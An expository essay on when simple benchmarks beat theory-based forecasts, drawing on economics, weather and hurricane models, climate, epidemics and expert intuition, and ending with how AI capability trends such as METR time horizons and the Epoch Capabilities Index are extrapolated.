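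The last column adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Clements and Hendry call this an intercept correction, and economists often make such adjustments to published forecasts. The correction works perfectly here because the rest of the model is still right.

Both remedies forecast worse than the fitted model in calm times. If the average never moved and the series had ordinary random shocks, the no-change forecast's squared error would be a third larger than the fitted model's. The corrected model's squared error would be twice the fitted model's, because last year's error would be just noise.

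The British money supply in the 1980s is a real example. In 1984, banks began to pay interest on accounts that counted towards M1, a narrow measure of the money supply, and people held much more money in them. Clements and Hendry fitted a model to data from 1964 to mid-1985. For the next four years, the model's quarterly forecasts were that the real money supply would fall, but it was rising at its fastest rate on record. Nearly all the outcomes were outside the model's 95% ranges. The same fitted model, rewritten to start from the latest changes, did not have this downward bias.

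Which model predicts best also depends on how often the forecaster can make a new forecast. A Norwegian study compared the central bank's model with a rule that extended the latest growth rate. When the researchers forecast 12 quarters at once, the bank's model did best and the rule did worst. When they split the same period into three parts and made new forecasts for each, the rule did best.

Clements and Hendry rank overfitting and estimation error well below location shifts (changes in long-run averages) as causes of forecast failure, by which they mean forecasts much less accurate than the model's past record suggested. In one of their simulations, they kept the long-run averages fixed and made enormous changes to all of the model's other coefficients, yet the data looked almost the same. Moving the averages by only three standard deviations of the usual error changed the data drastically.

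This fits the ice-cream example, where estimation error made every forecast slightly worse but didn't keep the forecasts too high or too low for years. Their ranking, however, assumes that each variable has plenty of data. Markowitz's portfolios did terribly even though there was no break, because ten years of returns was far too little data to estimate the weights.

### Why plain averages of forecasts are hard to beat

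Suppose two forecasts are right on average, have RMSEs of 4 and 5, and have errors that correlate at .5. Their simple average has a mean squared error of (16 + 25 + 2 × 10)/4 = 15.25, or an RMSE of 3.9. This is lower than either forecast's RMSE because the errors partly cancel.

The best weights are 71% and 29%, but they only reduce the RMSE to 3.8, which is another case of a flat maximum. Forecasters have to estimate these weights from past errors. With two forecasts, they need about 15 past results before estimated weights beat equal ones. With ten forecasts and the same possible gain, they have to estimate nine weights instead of one, so they need about 130 past results, or 33 years of quarterly forecasts.

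Economists call the success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), "optimally" estimated weights often give larger squared errors than equal weights. In 2009, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attributed this to errors in estimating the weights, as in the example. Their explanation works only if the best weights would improve little on equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites calculations by Graham Elliott showing that this gain is often too small to outweigh the estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that structural breaks can make estimated weights unreliable, since a method that did well before a break may do badly after it.

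Comparisons between weighting schemes are also hard to judge. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), the uncertainty from fitting the underlying models can easily hide even large differences due to the weights. Some of the ties between equal and estimated weights may therefore occur because the tests are too weak to detect a difference.

Averaging helps much less when the forecasts are alike. If two forecasts each have an RMSE of 4 and their errors have a correlation of .95, their average has an RMSE of 3.95. *Forecasting* therefore recommends combining diverse methods. But averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, as when almost every professional failed to predict the inflation of 2021.

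### Why counting parameters can mislead

An extra parameter adds less variance when its estimate is shrunk. When the ice-cream seller shrank the estimated effect to a fifth, its variance fell from 4 to 0.16. Statisticians count a parameter shrunk to a fifth as a fifth of a parameter, and add up these fractions to get a model's effective number of parameters. Ten such effects, each shrunk to a fifth, count as two parameters. The total error with them included would be about 108, compared with 110 if they were all left out.

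A model can even have more parameters than data and do little harm to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has 100 observations of pure noise and fits a regression to useless random predictors. The best forecast is always zero. With more than 100 predictors, the forecaster uses the smallest coefficients that fit the past perfectly, as in the stock-market model with 12,000 predictors. The table shows how much the regression's squared error on new data exceeds the error from predicting zero.

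| Useless predictors | Extra squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 102% |
| 90 | 1,000% |
| 110 | 1,111% |
| 200 | 101% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

The regression with 10,000 predictors fits the past noise perfectly, yet it forecasts better than the one with ten. When there are about as many predictors as observations, fitting the data closely requires large coefficients, which produce erratic forecasts on new data. With 10,000 predictors, the coefficients can all be tiny, and their effects on new data almost cancel. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent, because the error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model gets larger.

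This method can do little harm without forecasting well. If one of 1,000 such predictors had a real effect, the method would on average estimate it at a tenth of its true size. Very large models predict well when they have a lot of data, as in M5, or when the real pattern happens to be the kind their fitting method shrinks least.

For forecasting, a better measure of a model's simplicity is therefore how little its forecasts would change if the forecaster fitted it to a different sample. By that measure, the stock-market model was fairly simple, but Markowitz's method with 25 assets was not.

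### What does losing to a benchmark prove?

People often conclude from a lost contest that the theory behind the losing model is false. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model expresses the theory correctly, and the data measure what the theory is about.
2. If the theory is true, the model would forecast better than the benchmark if its coefficients were exactly right.
3. In that case, it also forecasts better with coefficients estimated from the available data.
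4. A model that forecasts better on average will win the contest.
5. The model lost.
6. Therefore, the theory is false.

The conclusion follows if all the premises are true. But a model can forecast worse than its rival because the data are poor measures of what the theory describes. For example, a theory may be about expected inflation, which nobody observes directly.

A true theory may also give a forecaster no advantage even with perfect coefficients. Engel and West showed this for exchange rates that already reflect expected news, and a central bank can hide the effect of unemployment on inflation by offsetting it. Sometimes the causes become known too late to help. In Shmueli's example, a wine's quality depends partly on the barrel, but a forecaster can't use that fact while the grapes are still on the vine.

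#### The handicap of a larger model

The ice-cream example shows that a true model can lose when its coefficients have to be estimated. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, consider the opposite case, where the smaller benchmark model is true and the larger model's extra coefficients are truly zero. Estimating them only adds noise, so the larger model should lose, and a tie is evidence in its favour. They measure this disadvantage by the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts and subtract it from the larger model's average squared error.

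They forecast American GDP growth for 80 quarters from 1985, with and without an index of economic activity. In one version of the test, the squared error was 3.93 with the index and 3.89 without it, so the index seemed useless. But the handicap of the model with the index was about 1, and after they subtracted it, the index clearly helped. For monthly stock returns, adding the dividend yield raised the squared error from 18.92 to 19.57, and subtracting a handicap of about 0.67 only made the two models about equal.

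Clark and West claim that a true theory can forecast worse than a simpler model, not that it must. The ice-cream seller's fuller model should forecast worse with fewer than 100 days of data and better with more. A model can also pass the corrected test and still forecast slightly worse than the benchmark, as the GDP model and some Taylor-rule models of exchange rates did.

#### How weak are the tests?

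Even a model that forecasts better on average can do worse in a particular sample by chance. In one of Clark and West's simulations, an extra predictor with the right coefficient would have reduced the squared error by about 5%. They fitted the models to 120 months of data and tested them on 360. The ordinary comparison detected the improvement in only 3.1% of trials, while the corrected comparison detected it in 19%.

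Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that economists should usually trust a significance test on the whole sample over a test on held-back data, because holding back data wastes information. In their simulations without data mining (trying many predictors and reporting the best), the whole-sample tests were always better at detecting a real relationship. They point out that data mining is just as possible with held-back data.

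Their argument is right, but only if the significance test allows for every predictor anyone has tried, and nobody knows how many have been tried for stock returns. Data that arrive after a paper is published avoid this problem because its authors couldn't have searched them, and many stock-market predictors have done badly on such data. A whole-sample test can also detect a relationship that held for only part of the period, which doesn't help a forecaster if the relationship has since ended.

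#### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli argues that researchers confuse explanation with prediction. Researchers testing an explanation want a model that represents the causes correctly, so they worry mainly about bias. A forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias to reduce the variance. The best model for one aim may therefore be wrong for the other.

Successful forecasts don't prove a theory true either. Sailors long navigated with the help of Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. The no-change forecast of an exchange rate likewise doesn't explain what moves currencies, however often it is more accurate than other forecasts.

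### What would a new policy do?

Suppose a city's buses carry 100,000 passengers a day, and a no-change forecast has always been accurate. The city considers permanently halving its fares. The forecast is still 100,000, because it doesn't depend on fares.

Using past fares in a regression may not solve the problem. Suppose the city has held occasional half-price days, on which 130,000 people travelled. A regression would predict that a permanent cut would bring 30% more passengers. But many of the extra passengers had saved up their trips for a cheap day, which they would have no reason to do if every day were cheap. The permanent cut might bring only 10% more.

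In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one economic policy may change under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new rules. To predict the effect of permanently lower fares, the city needs a theory of how people plan their trips, or an experiment with a lasting fare cut. It can still start from the benchmark and add the expected effect, which gives 110,000.

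Clements and Hendry add that a model can forecast badly and still be right about policy. Their money model may have correctly described how people respond to interest rates, even though its forecasts failed because it left out the new interest on bank accounts. But Lucas's argument shows only that policymakers need a theory, not that any existing theory is good enough.

### The case against forgiving theories

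Poor data, a small sample, a break or a clever central bank can make a true theory predict badly, but people can also use them to excuse a false one. Shmueli wants to keep explanation and prediction separate, but still calls prediction a "reality check" on theories and thinks researchers should report how well their explanations predict. Few researchers do. A search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, and only seven of those had built or tested their predictions properly.

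How much a loss should count against a theory depends on how often a true theory would lose the same contest. Suppose that models based on true theories lose 60% of the time and those based on false ones lose 90% of the time. A single loss then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 60/90, or two-thirds. Someone who started at 50% should go down only to 40%. After five independent losses, though, the probability is about 12%. (Five studies of the same currencies in the same decade are far from independent.)

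A single loss should count for much more against a model if the test rules out the usual explanations, as Meese and Rogoff's tests did for poor estimates and unknown inputs. The first GDP result is weaker evidence because the larger model lost only narrowly and had a known handicap.

Defenders of a theory can also test their explanation for a failed forecast. If the British money model failed only because it left out the interest on bank accounts, adding that interest rate should make it forecast well in later years. If it still fails, the missing rate was not the only cause.

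## When do experts and theory-rich models win?

In weather forecasting, models built from the laws of physics have clearly beaten simple benchmarks for decades, although a true theory does not always forecast best. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid and estimate the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity at each point. A computer then uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how these will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until the forecast reaches next week. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the number of grid points at about half a billion.

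### Weather

Meteorologists use two main benchmarks. "Persistence" is the no-change forecast, and "climatology" is the historical average, usually for the time of year.

The physical models didn't beat these benchmarks at first. In 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made four forecasts on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Lynch recreated them in *The ENIAC Forecasts* and found that persistence had a smaller RMSE in three of the four cases. The American government soon set up a regular computer forecasting service, but its early models had serious defects. According to *The decade the forecast got good* (2026), Fred Shuman, the service's first employee, wrote that its first effective model came only in 1958. Computers couldn't solve the full equations until the 1970s, so someone who judged the physics by these early results would have rejected a true theory.

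Since about 1980, weather forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by roughly one day of range per decade. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that a one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980. When European governments founded a joint forecasting centre in the 1970s, skill at ten days was "little more than a dream". Lynch's *Weather and climate forecasting* reports that forecasts reached that level in February 2010.

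*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) compared several forecasting methods on the weather of 2017 and 2018. The table gives the RMSE in °C for temperatures about 1.5 km above sea level.

| Method | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.23 | 4.56 |
| Average for the calendar week | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Simple neural network | 2.87 | 3.37 |
| Physical model, 310 km grid | 3.09 | 3.83 |
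| Physical model, 210 km grid | 1.85 | 2.52 |
| European Centre's full model | 1.36 | 2.03 |

The no-change forecast is more accurate than the weekly average only for about the first day and a half. The full physical model's error is 39% of the weekly average's at three days and 58% at five. The model's advantage keeps shrinking until about two weeks ahead, which scientists think is roughly the limit for predicting the weather on a particular day.

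Having the right physical laws isn't enough. The model with the coarsest grid was less accurate than the weekly average five days ahead, though nobody had tuned it for that resolution. Even the full model was slightly worse than the weekly average at predicting six-hour rainfall. RMSE penalizes a slightly misplaced storm twice, once where the rain fell and once where the model put it. The rainfall data were also unreliable.

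A good forecast also needs an accurate starting point. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that went badly wrong. Meteorologists traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where they had few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half.

### Hurricanes

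The US National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against a benchmark called CLIPER5. This statistical model combines a storm's current motion with the past behaviour of other storms, and ignores the rest of the atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give the formula:

skill = 100 × (benchmark's error − forecast's error) / benchmark's error

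A score of 0 means the forecast was no better than CLIPER5. The benchmark's error also indicates how difficult a season was to forecast. In 2025, the center's average error in predicting Atlantic storms' wind speeds five days ahead rose to 20.4 knots, from 13.6 over the previous five years. But the error of the equivalent benchmark for wind speed rose even more, to 37.8 knots from 19.9. Skill therefore rose from 32% to 46%, although the forecasts were less accurate.

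The next table shows how far forecasts of a storm's position were from its actual position in the 2025 Atlantic season, in nautical miles.

| Method | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPER5 | 89 | 191 | 294 | 429 |
| American global physical model | 46 | 79 | 129 | 362 |
| European global physical model | 38 | 65 | 103 | 175 |
| Official forecast | 31 | 49 | 81 | 169 |
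| Google DeepMind's model | 26 | 41 | 67 | 173 |

Both physical models beat the benchmark, although the American one barely did at five days. Predicting a storm's strength is harder than predicting its path, because strength depends on small-scale processes near the centre that a global grid can miss. The European model predicted storms' paths very well but had little or no skill at predicting their strength.

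#### Learned models take the lead

Google DeepMind's model learned from past weather and has no built-in equations of motion. In the table, it beats the official forecast up to three days ahead. Its lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by meteorologist Michael Lowry, reports that through September 6 the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones. The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength. The best strength forecasts came from combining several models and correcting for their recent errors.

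Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gain would have taken about ten years at the usual rate of progress. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would strike the western Florida Panhandle in October 2026, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana.

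The official forecasters could see the model's predictions and still predicted storm tracks less accurately. This resembles a clinician overruling a formula, but the forecasters have a reason to accept some loss of accuracy. A model's predictions can change sharply every six hours, and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts had the smallest errors overall but jumped around, while the official forecasts moved steadily towards the right track.

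Dan Brown, who runs the center's operations, says that specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's structure (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, AFP via eNCA, 2026). These data could reveal the equivalent of a broken leg, a decisive fact that the model lacks. The 2026 track errors suggest that such facts are too rare, or too hard to interpret, to offset the model's advantage.

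#### What the learned models owe to physics

Brown also points out that physics-based models produced the baseline data on which the AI models trained. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so meteorologists use a physical model to estimate what the atmosphere was doing between the measurements, and the result is called a reanalysis. DeepMind's model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. Models like it also need a physical model to estimate the starting state for each new forecast.

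Learned models can inherit faults from these data. A reanalysis is usually too coarse to show the strongest winds near a storm's centre, so a model trained on it tends to forecast storms that are too weak. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a persistent problem. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model was worse at predicting storm strength than a simple historical benchmark. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the model's error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. DeepMind's model also trained on a separate record of nearly 5,000 storms, which probably helped it avoid the problem.

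Its success is therefore a win for a large model with a lot of good data, like the wins in the M5 sales contest. Much of that data came from physics, but the forecaster no longer has to solve the physical equations for each forecast.

### Global temperature

Physics may predict the average temperature in 2050, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that year, because the average depends on how much heat the Earth absorbs and loses. Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and Willie Soon challenged such predictions in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making* (2009), arguing that climate models should have to beat a forecast of no change because past temperatures had varied irregularly.

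"Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making" tested a no-change forecast against British records of global temperature from 1850 to 2007. The forecast missed by an average of only 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years. The paper then tested a warming rate of 0.03°C a year, which the UN's climate panel had projected in 1992. The two methods were about equally accurate from 1992 to 2008. Applied to the years 1851 to 1975, the panel's rate produced errors more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

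The second test was unfair to the panel, which had based its projection on a rapid rise in greenhouse gases and had never projected that rate for the 19th century. Carbon dioxide in the air increased by about 16% in the 125 years before 1975, and by about 19% in the 32 years after 1992. A theory that more carbon dioxide causes more warming doesn't imply equal warming in both periods.

Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes gave a more careful reply in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (2011). They compared forecasts from a British climate model and statistical time-series models up to about a decade ahead. The statistical models did well, and the climate model's forecasts had clear weaknesses. Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining the two approaches, which is reasonable because natural variation can hide much of the warming over such a period.

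Temperatures since 2007 show how much the forecast horizon matters. In NASA's record, 2007 was 0.66°C above the 1951–80 average. The table compares two forecasts that start from that year, one of no change and one of warming at the panel's old rate.

| Period | Average error, no change | Average error, 0.03°C a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 | 0.05°C | 0.12°C |
| 2015–2025 | 0.34°C | 0.09°C |

The no-change forecast was more accurate than the panel's for the first seven years, but much less accurate after that. By 2025 it was 0.53°C too low, about three times the average error that Green and colleagues had found for forecasts 20 years ahead. The panel's rate of warming was somewhat too high, and the choice of starting year makes its forecast look better. Starting from 1990, the panel's forecast for 2025 would have been about 0.3°C too high, but the no-change forecast would have been more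 than 0.7°C too low.

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. Some of the others failed because they assumed the wrong amount of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. After the researchers allowed for this, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the observations. As published, the 17 projections scored about 0.7 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Meese and Rogoff made a similar correction for exchange-rate models by using the true later values of their inputs, but those models still did no better than predicting no change.

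These results don't show that climate models beat every simple method. By 2007 the world had been warming for three decades, and extending that trend would have given a forecast for 2025 only about 0.2°C too low. Theory was most valuable earlier, when there was no warming trend to extend. In 1972, after about 30 years with no overall warming, the British meteorologist John Sawyer used the expected increase in carbon dioxide to predict a rise of 0.6°C by 2000. Temperatures rose by a little over half a degree, which neither a no-change forecast nor the trend of the previous 30 years would have predicted.

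### Epidemics

Epidemiologists also have a theory with a sound core. In the simplest model of an epidemic,

new infections = b × infected people × susceptible people / population

where b depends on how easily the disease spreads and how often people meet. The equation explains why cases first grow faster and faster and then decline as fewer people are left to infect. But b changes when people stay at home or a new variant appears.

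From April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. Some used equations like this one, and others used statistics or machine learning. The benchmark was a no-change forecast of weekly deaths, with a range around it based on past changes. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) studied 27 models that had forecast deaths regularly. About a third failed to beat the benchmark. A combination of all the eligible models was the most consistently accurate.

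Forecast errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Suppose there are 10,000 cases this week, and a forecaster can't tell whether they are growing by 10% or 30% a week. The two rates give 11,000 or 13,000 cases next week and about 15,000 or 29,000 in four weeks. In 20 weeks they give about 67,000 or 1.9 million, though people will probably have changed their behaviour long before then.

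Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, since most deaths follow infections by several weeks and a rise in cases gives some warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts one to four weeks ahead from 24 teams. Most beat the no-change benchmark overall, but they did worst when cases were rising or falling fast. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, which was when hospitals most needed a warning, ranges that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half of the time.

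### When is an expert's intuition trustworthy?

Weather and climate forecasters can write their theories as equations, but many experts rely on intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein admired such experts, while Daniel Kahneman had spent a career studying their mistakes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

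Firefighters often meet both conditions. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. One case can't show how often such feelings are false alarms, but the cues were real, and firefighters see many fires and learn within minutes whether they were right.

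In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner with positions from real games, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The master's skill depended on patterns that recur in real games.

Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. Someone who predicts whether countries will break up within ten years has to wait a decade for each answer, and the next country will differ from the last in many ways. Tetlock's experts nevertheless became more confident as they learned more. Forecasters could learn much more easily in the tournament that produced superforecasters, because its questions had answers within about a year and the organisers scored every forecast.

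Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early 20th-century doctor who was famous for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients' tongues by hand, without washing between patients, and probably infected many of them. The predictions kept coming true, so the doctor had no reason to doubt them.

When both conditions hold, an expert's intuition is worth considering, but a machine may still do better. Chess programs, for example, have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

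### What separates these cases from economics

Makridakis and colleagues give three reasons why social forecasts are less accurate than physical ones. Social scientists usually have a poor understanding of the causes, much of their data doesn't measure what they want to forecast, and the forecast itself can change the outcome. A forecast of higher inflation, for example, may lead the central bank to raise interest rates and prevent the increase. A hurricane forecast may lead people to evacuate, but it doesn't affect the hurricane.

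The table is my rough judgment of how the main cases compare.

| What people forecast | Do the causes work the same way over time? | Can forecasters measure the starting state? | Do they learn the result soon? | Does the forecast leave the outcome alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Global temperature | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Epidemics | Partly | Poorly | Yes | No |
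| Inflation | Partly | With delays | Yes | No |
| Exchange rates | Doubtful | Not expectations | Yes | No |

Quick feedback matters less for a theory than for an intuition. Exchange-rate forecasters see their errors every day but have still struggled to beat a forecast of no change, while climate scientists wait decades to check their forecasts and have done fairly well. Physicists could test the laws behind climate models in laboratories and in daily weather forecasts, so they knew that carbon dioxide traps heat without having to wait for the climate forecasts to be checked. Feedback did help weather forecasters find faults in models whose basic laws were already right.

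Accurate data on current conditions can improve a forecast even when the theory behind it is weak. Professional forecasters of inflation gain much of their advantage from information about the current quarter's prices that models don't yet include. This advantage fades as the horizon grows, and the forecaster then depends more on knowing what will change.

Theory can help most when a cause moves outside the range of past data. Rasp and colleagues warned in 2020 that ordinary neural networks were very bad at predicting climates unlike those in their training data. A no-change forecast also leaves out the effect of a new cause, and a trend can reflect it only after it has begun. But a theory is useful here only if its laws still hold in the new conditions. The physics of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat stays the same as its concentration rises, but people may respond to a permanent fare cut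 quite differently than they did to a half-price day.

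## Should trends or theoretical arguments weigh more in forecasting AI?

In 1972 John Sawyer had to forecast global warming from theory, because temperatures hadn't risen for 30 years. Some people who forecast AI argue that they also have to rely on theory, because AI will soon speed up its own development, which past data can't show. Others extend measured trends and point to the success of simple forecasts in economics and politics.

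The success of simple statistical models in other fields supports extending AI trends less than it seems to. The simple forecasts that beat theories of exchange rates and inflation mostly predicted no change, while people who extend AI trends predict continued rapid growth. A no-change forecast for AI would have been badly wrong in every recent year. The most comparable evidence comes from other technologies that improved steadily for decades.

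### Falling costs

Two simple rules describe how technologies get cheaper. Moore's law, in its general form, is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law is that the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, the two rules give the same forecast.

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested these and several other rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law produced the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind, according to the extracts in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule was badly wrong, the other usually was too. Moore's law is easier to use, since it doesn't require a forecast of production.

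Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong. They used yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. Each forecast started from the latest cost and continued the average change of the past five years. They made 6,391 of these forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. If each year's shock is independent of the last, the average squared error should be

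K² × (h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks (all in logarithms of cost). The h comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The h²/m comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that the forecast repeats every year. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

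| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The real squared errors were about twice what this formula implies, because fast years tended to follow fast years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, their predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon. Longer histories gave better forecasts, which suggests that most of the trends were fairly stable.

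Stable trends still leave a lot of uncertainty. Solar panels got about 10% cheaper each year from 1980 to 2013, when they cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" also uses a sample that makes extending trends look more accurate than it is. The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because they showed no clear improvement over the whole period. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. People who extend AI trends face the same problem, since they chose AI partly because it had been improving.

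#### Experts against trend lines

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) scored experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, against actual costs in 2019. The laws' forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their stated ranges contained those costs more often. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology.

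Experts may be reluctant to forecast a steep fall in prices even when the trend suggests one. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, although the price of solar power had fallen that much. Gambhir also warned that prices could stop falling, for example because of the cost of materials.

These are only six technologies over one period, and their costs are correlated, as one of the researchers acknowledges in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Still, the result differs from the M competitions, where damping a trend usually helped. Damping the trend in solar costs would have led forecasters to underestimate progress even more.

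### What people extrapolate in AI

AI ability has no natural unit like dollars per watt, which means the same thing every year. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

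A one-hour horizon means a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best model of early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Since 2024, the doubling time appeared to be nearer four months.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and asks when it will reach a working month, or 167 hours. That takes about 7.4 doublings. The date depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time, and on whether that time stays constant.

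| Assumption | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 30 | September 2027 |
| 7 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 38 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 52 | July 2029 |
| 7 months at first, each doubling 10% slower than the last | 71 | February 2031 |

On the second assumption, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 70 months. The horizon would become infinite in January 2031, so nobody can take the curve literally that far. Yet early data barely distinguish it from steady growth, because three doublings take 21 months at a steady pace, 19 if each is quicker than the last, and 23 if each is slower. A forecaster needs a theory, or much more data, to choose between curves that later differ by years.

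#### A combined index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models scored on different tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A 10-point rise may not mean the same gain in usefulness everywhere on the scale.

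The index began rising faster in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's trend lines rise 6 points a year for the best models without this feature and 14 points a year for the best reasoning models. In an analysis with data going back to 2021, Epoch AI found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. Extending the older trend of 6 points a year would have given a forecast of about 146 for November 2026, but the actual record was 174.

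The choice of starting point matters even after the break. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. The next table shows when a straight line from an earlier record through that one would reach 174.

| First point on the line | Points a year | Date for 174 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.2 | June 2027 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.9 | March 2027 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 18.2 | January 2027 |

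Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November 2026, before any of these dates.

The break also didn't appear on every measure. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four, but a single straight line fitted the fourth best. That measure comes from a test that gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up.

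### Who has forecast AI well?

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on standard tests. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the record in June 2022 was already 50.3%. On a broad test of knowledge, the forecasters expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%. But AI made less progress than they expected at recognising images altered to fool it.

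A year later, in a forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median AI expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the institute's later review of the tournament. The four AI questions covered the olympiad and three tests, including MATH.

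| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average chance given to what happened on the four AI questions | 9.7% | 24.6% |

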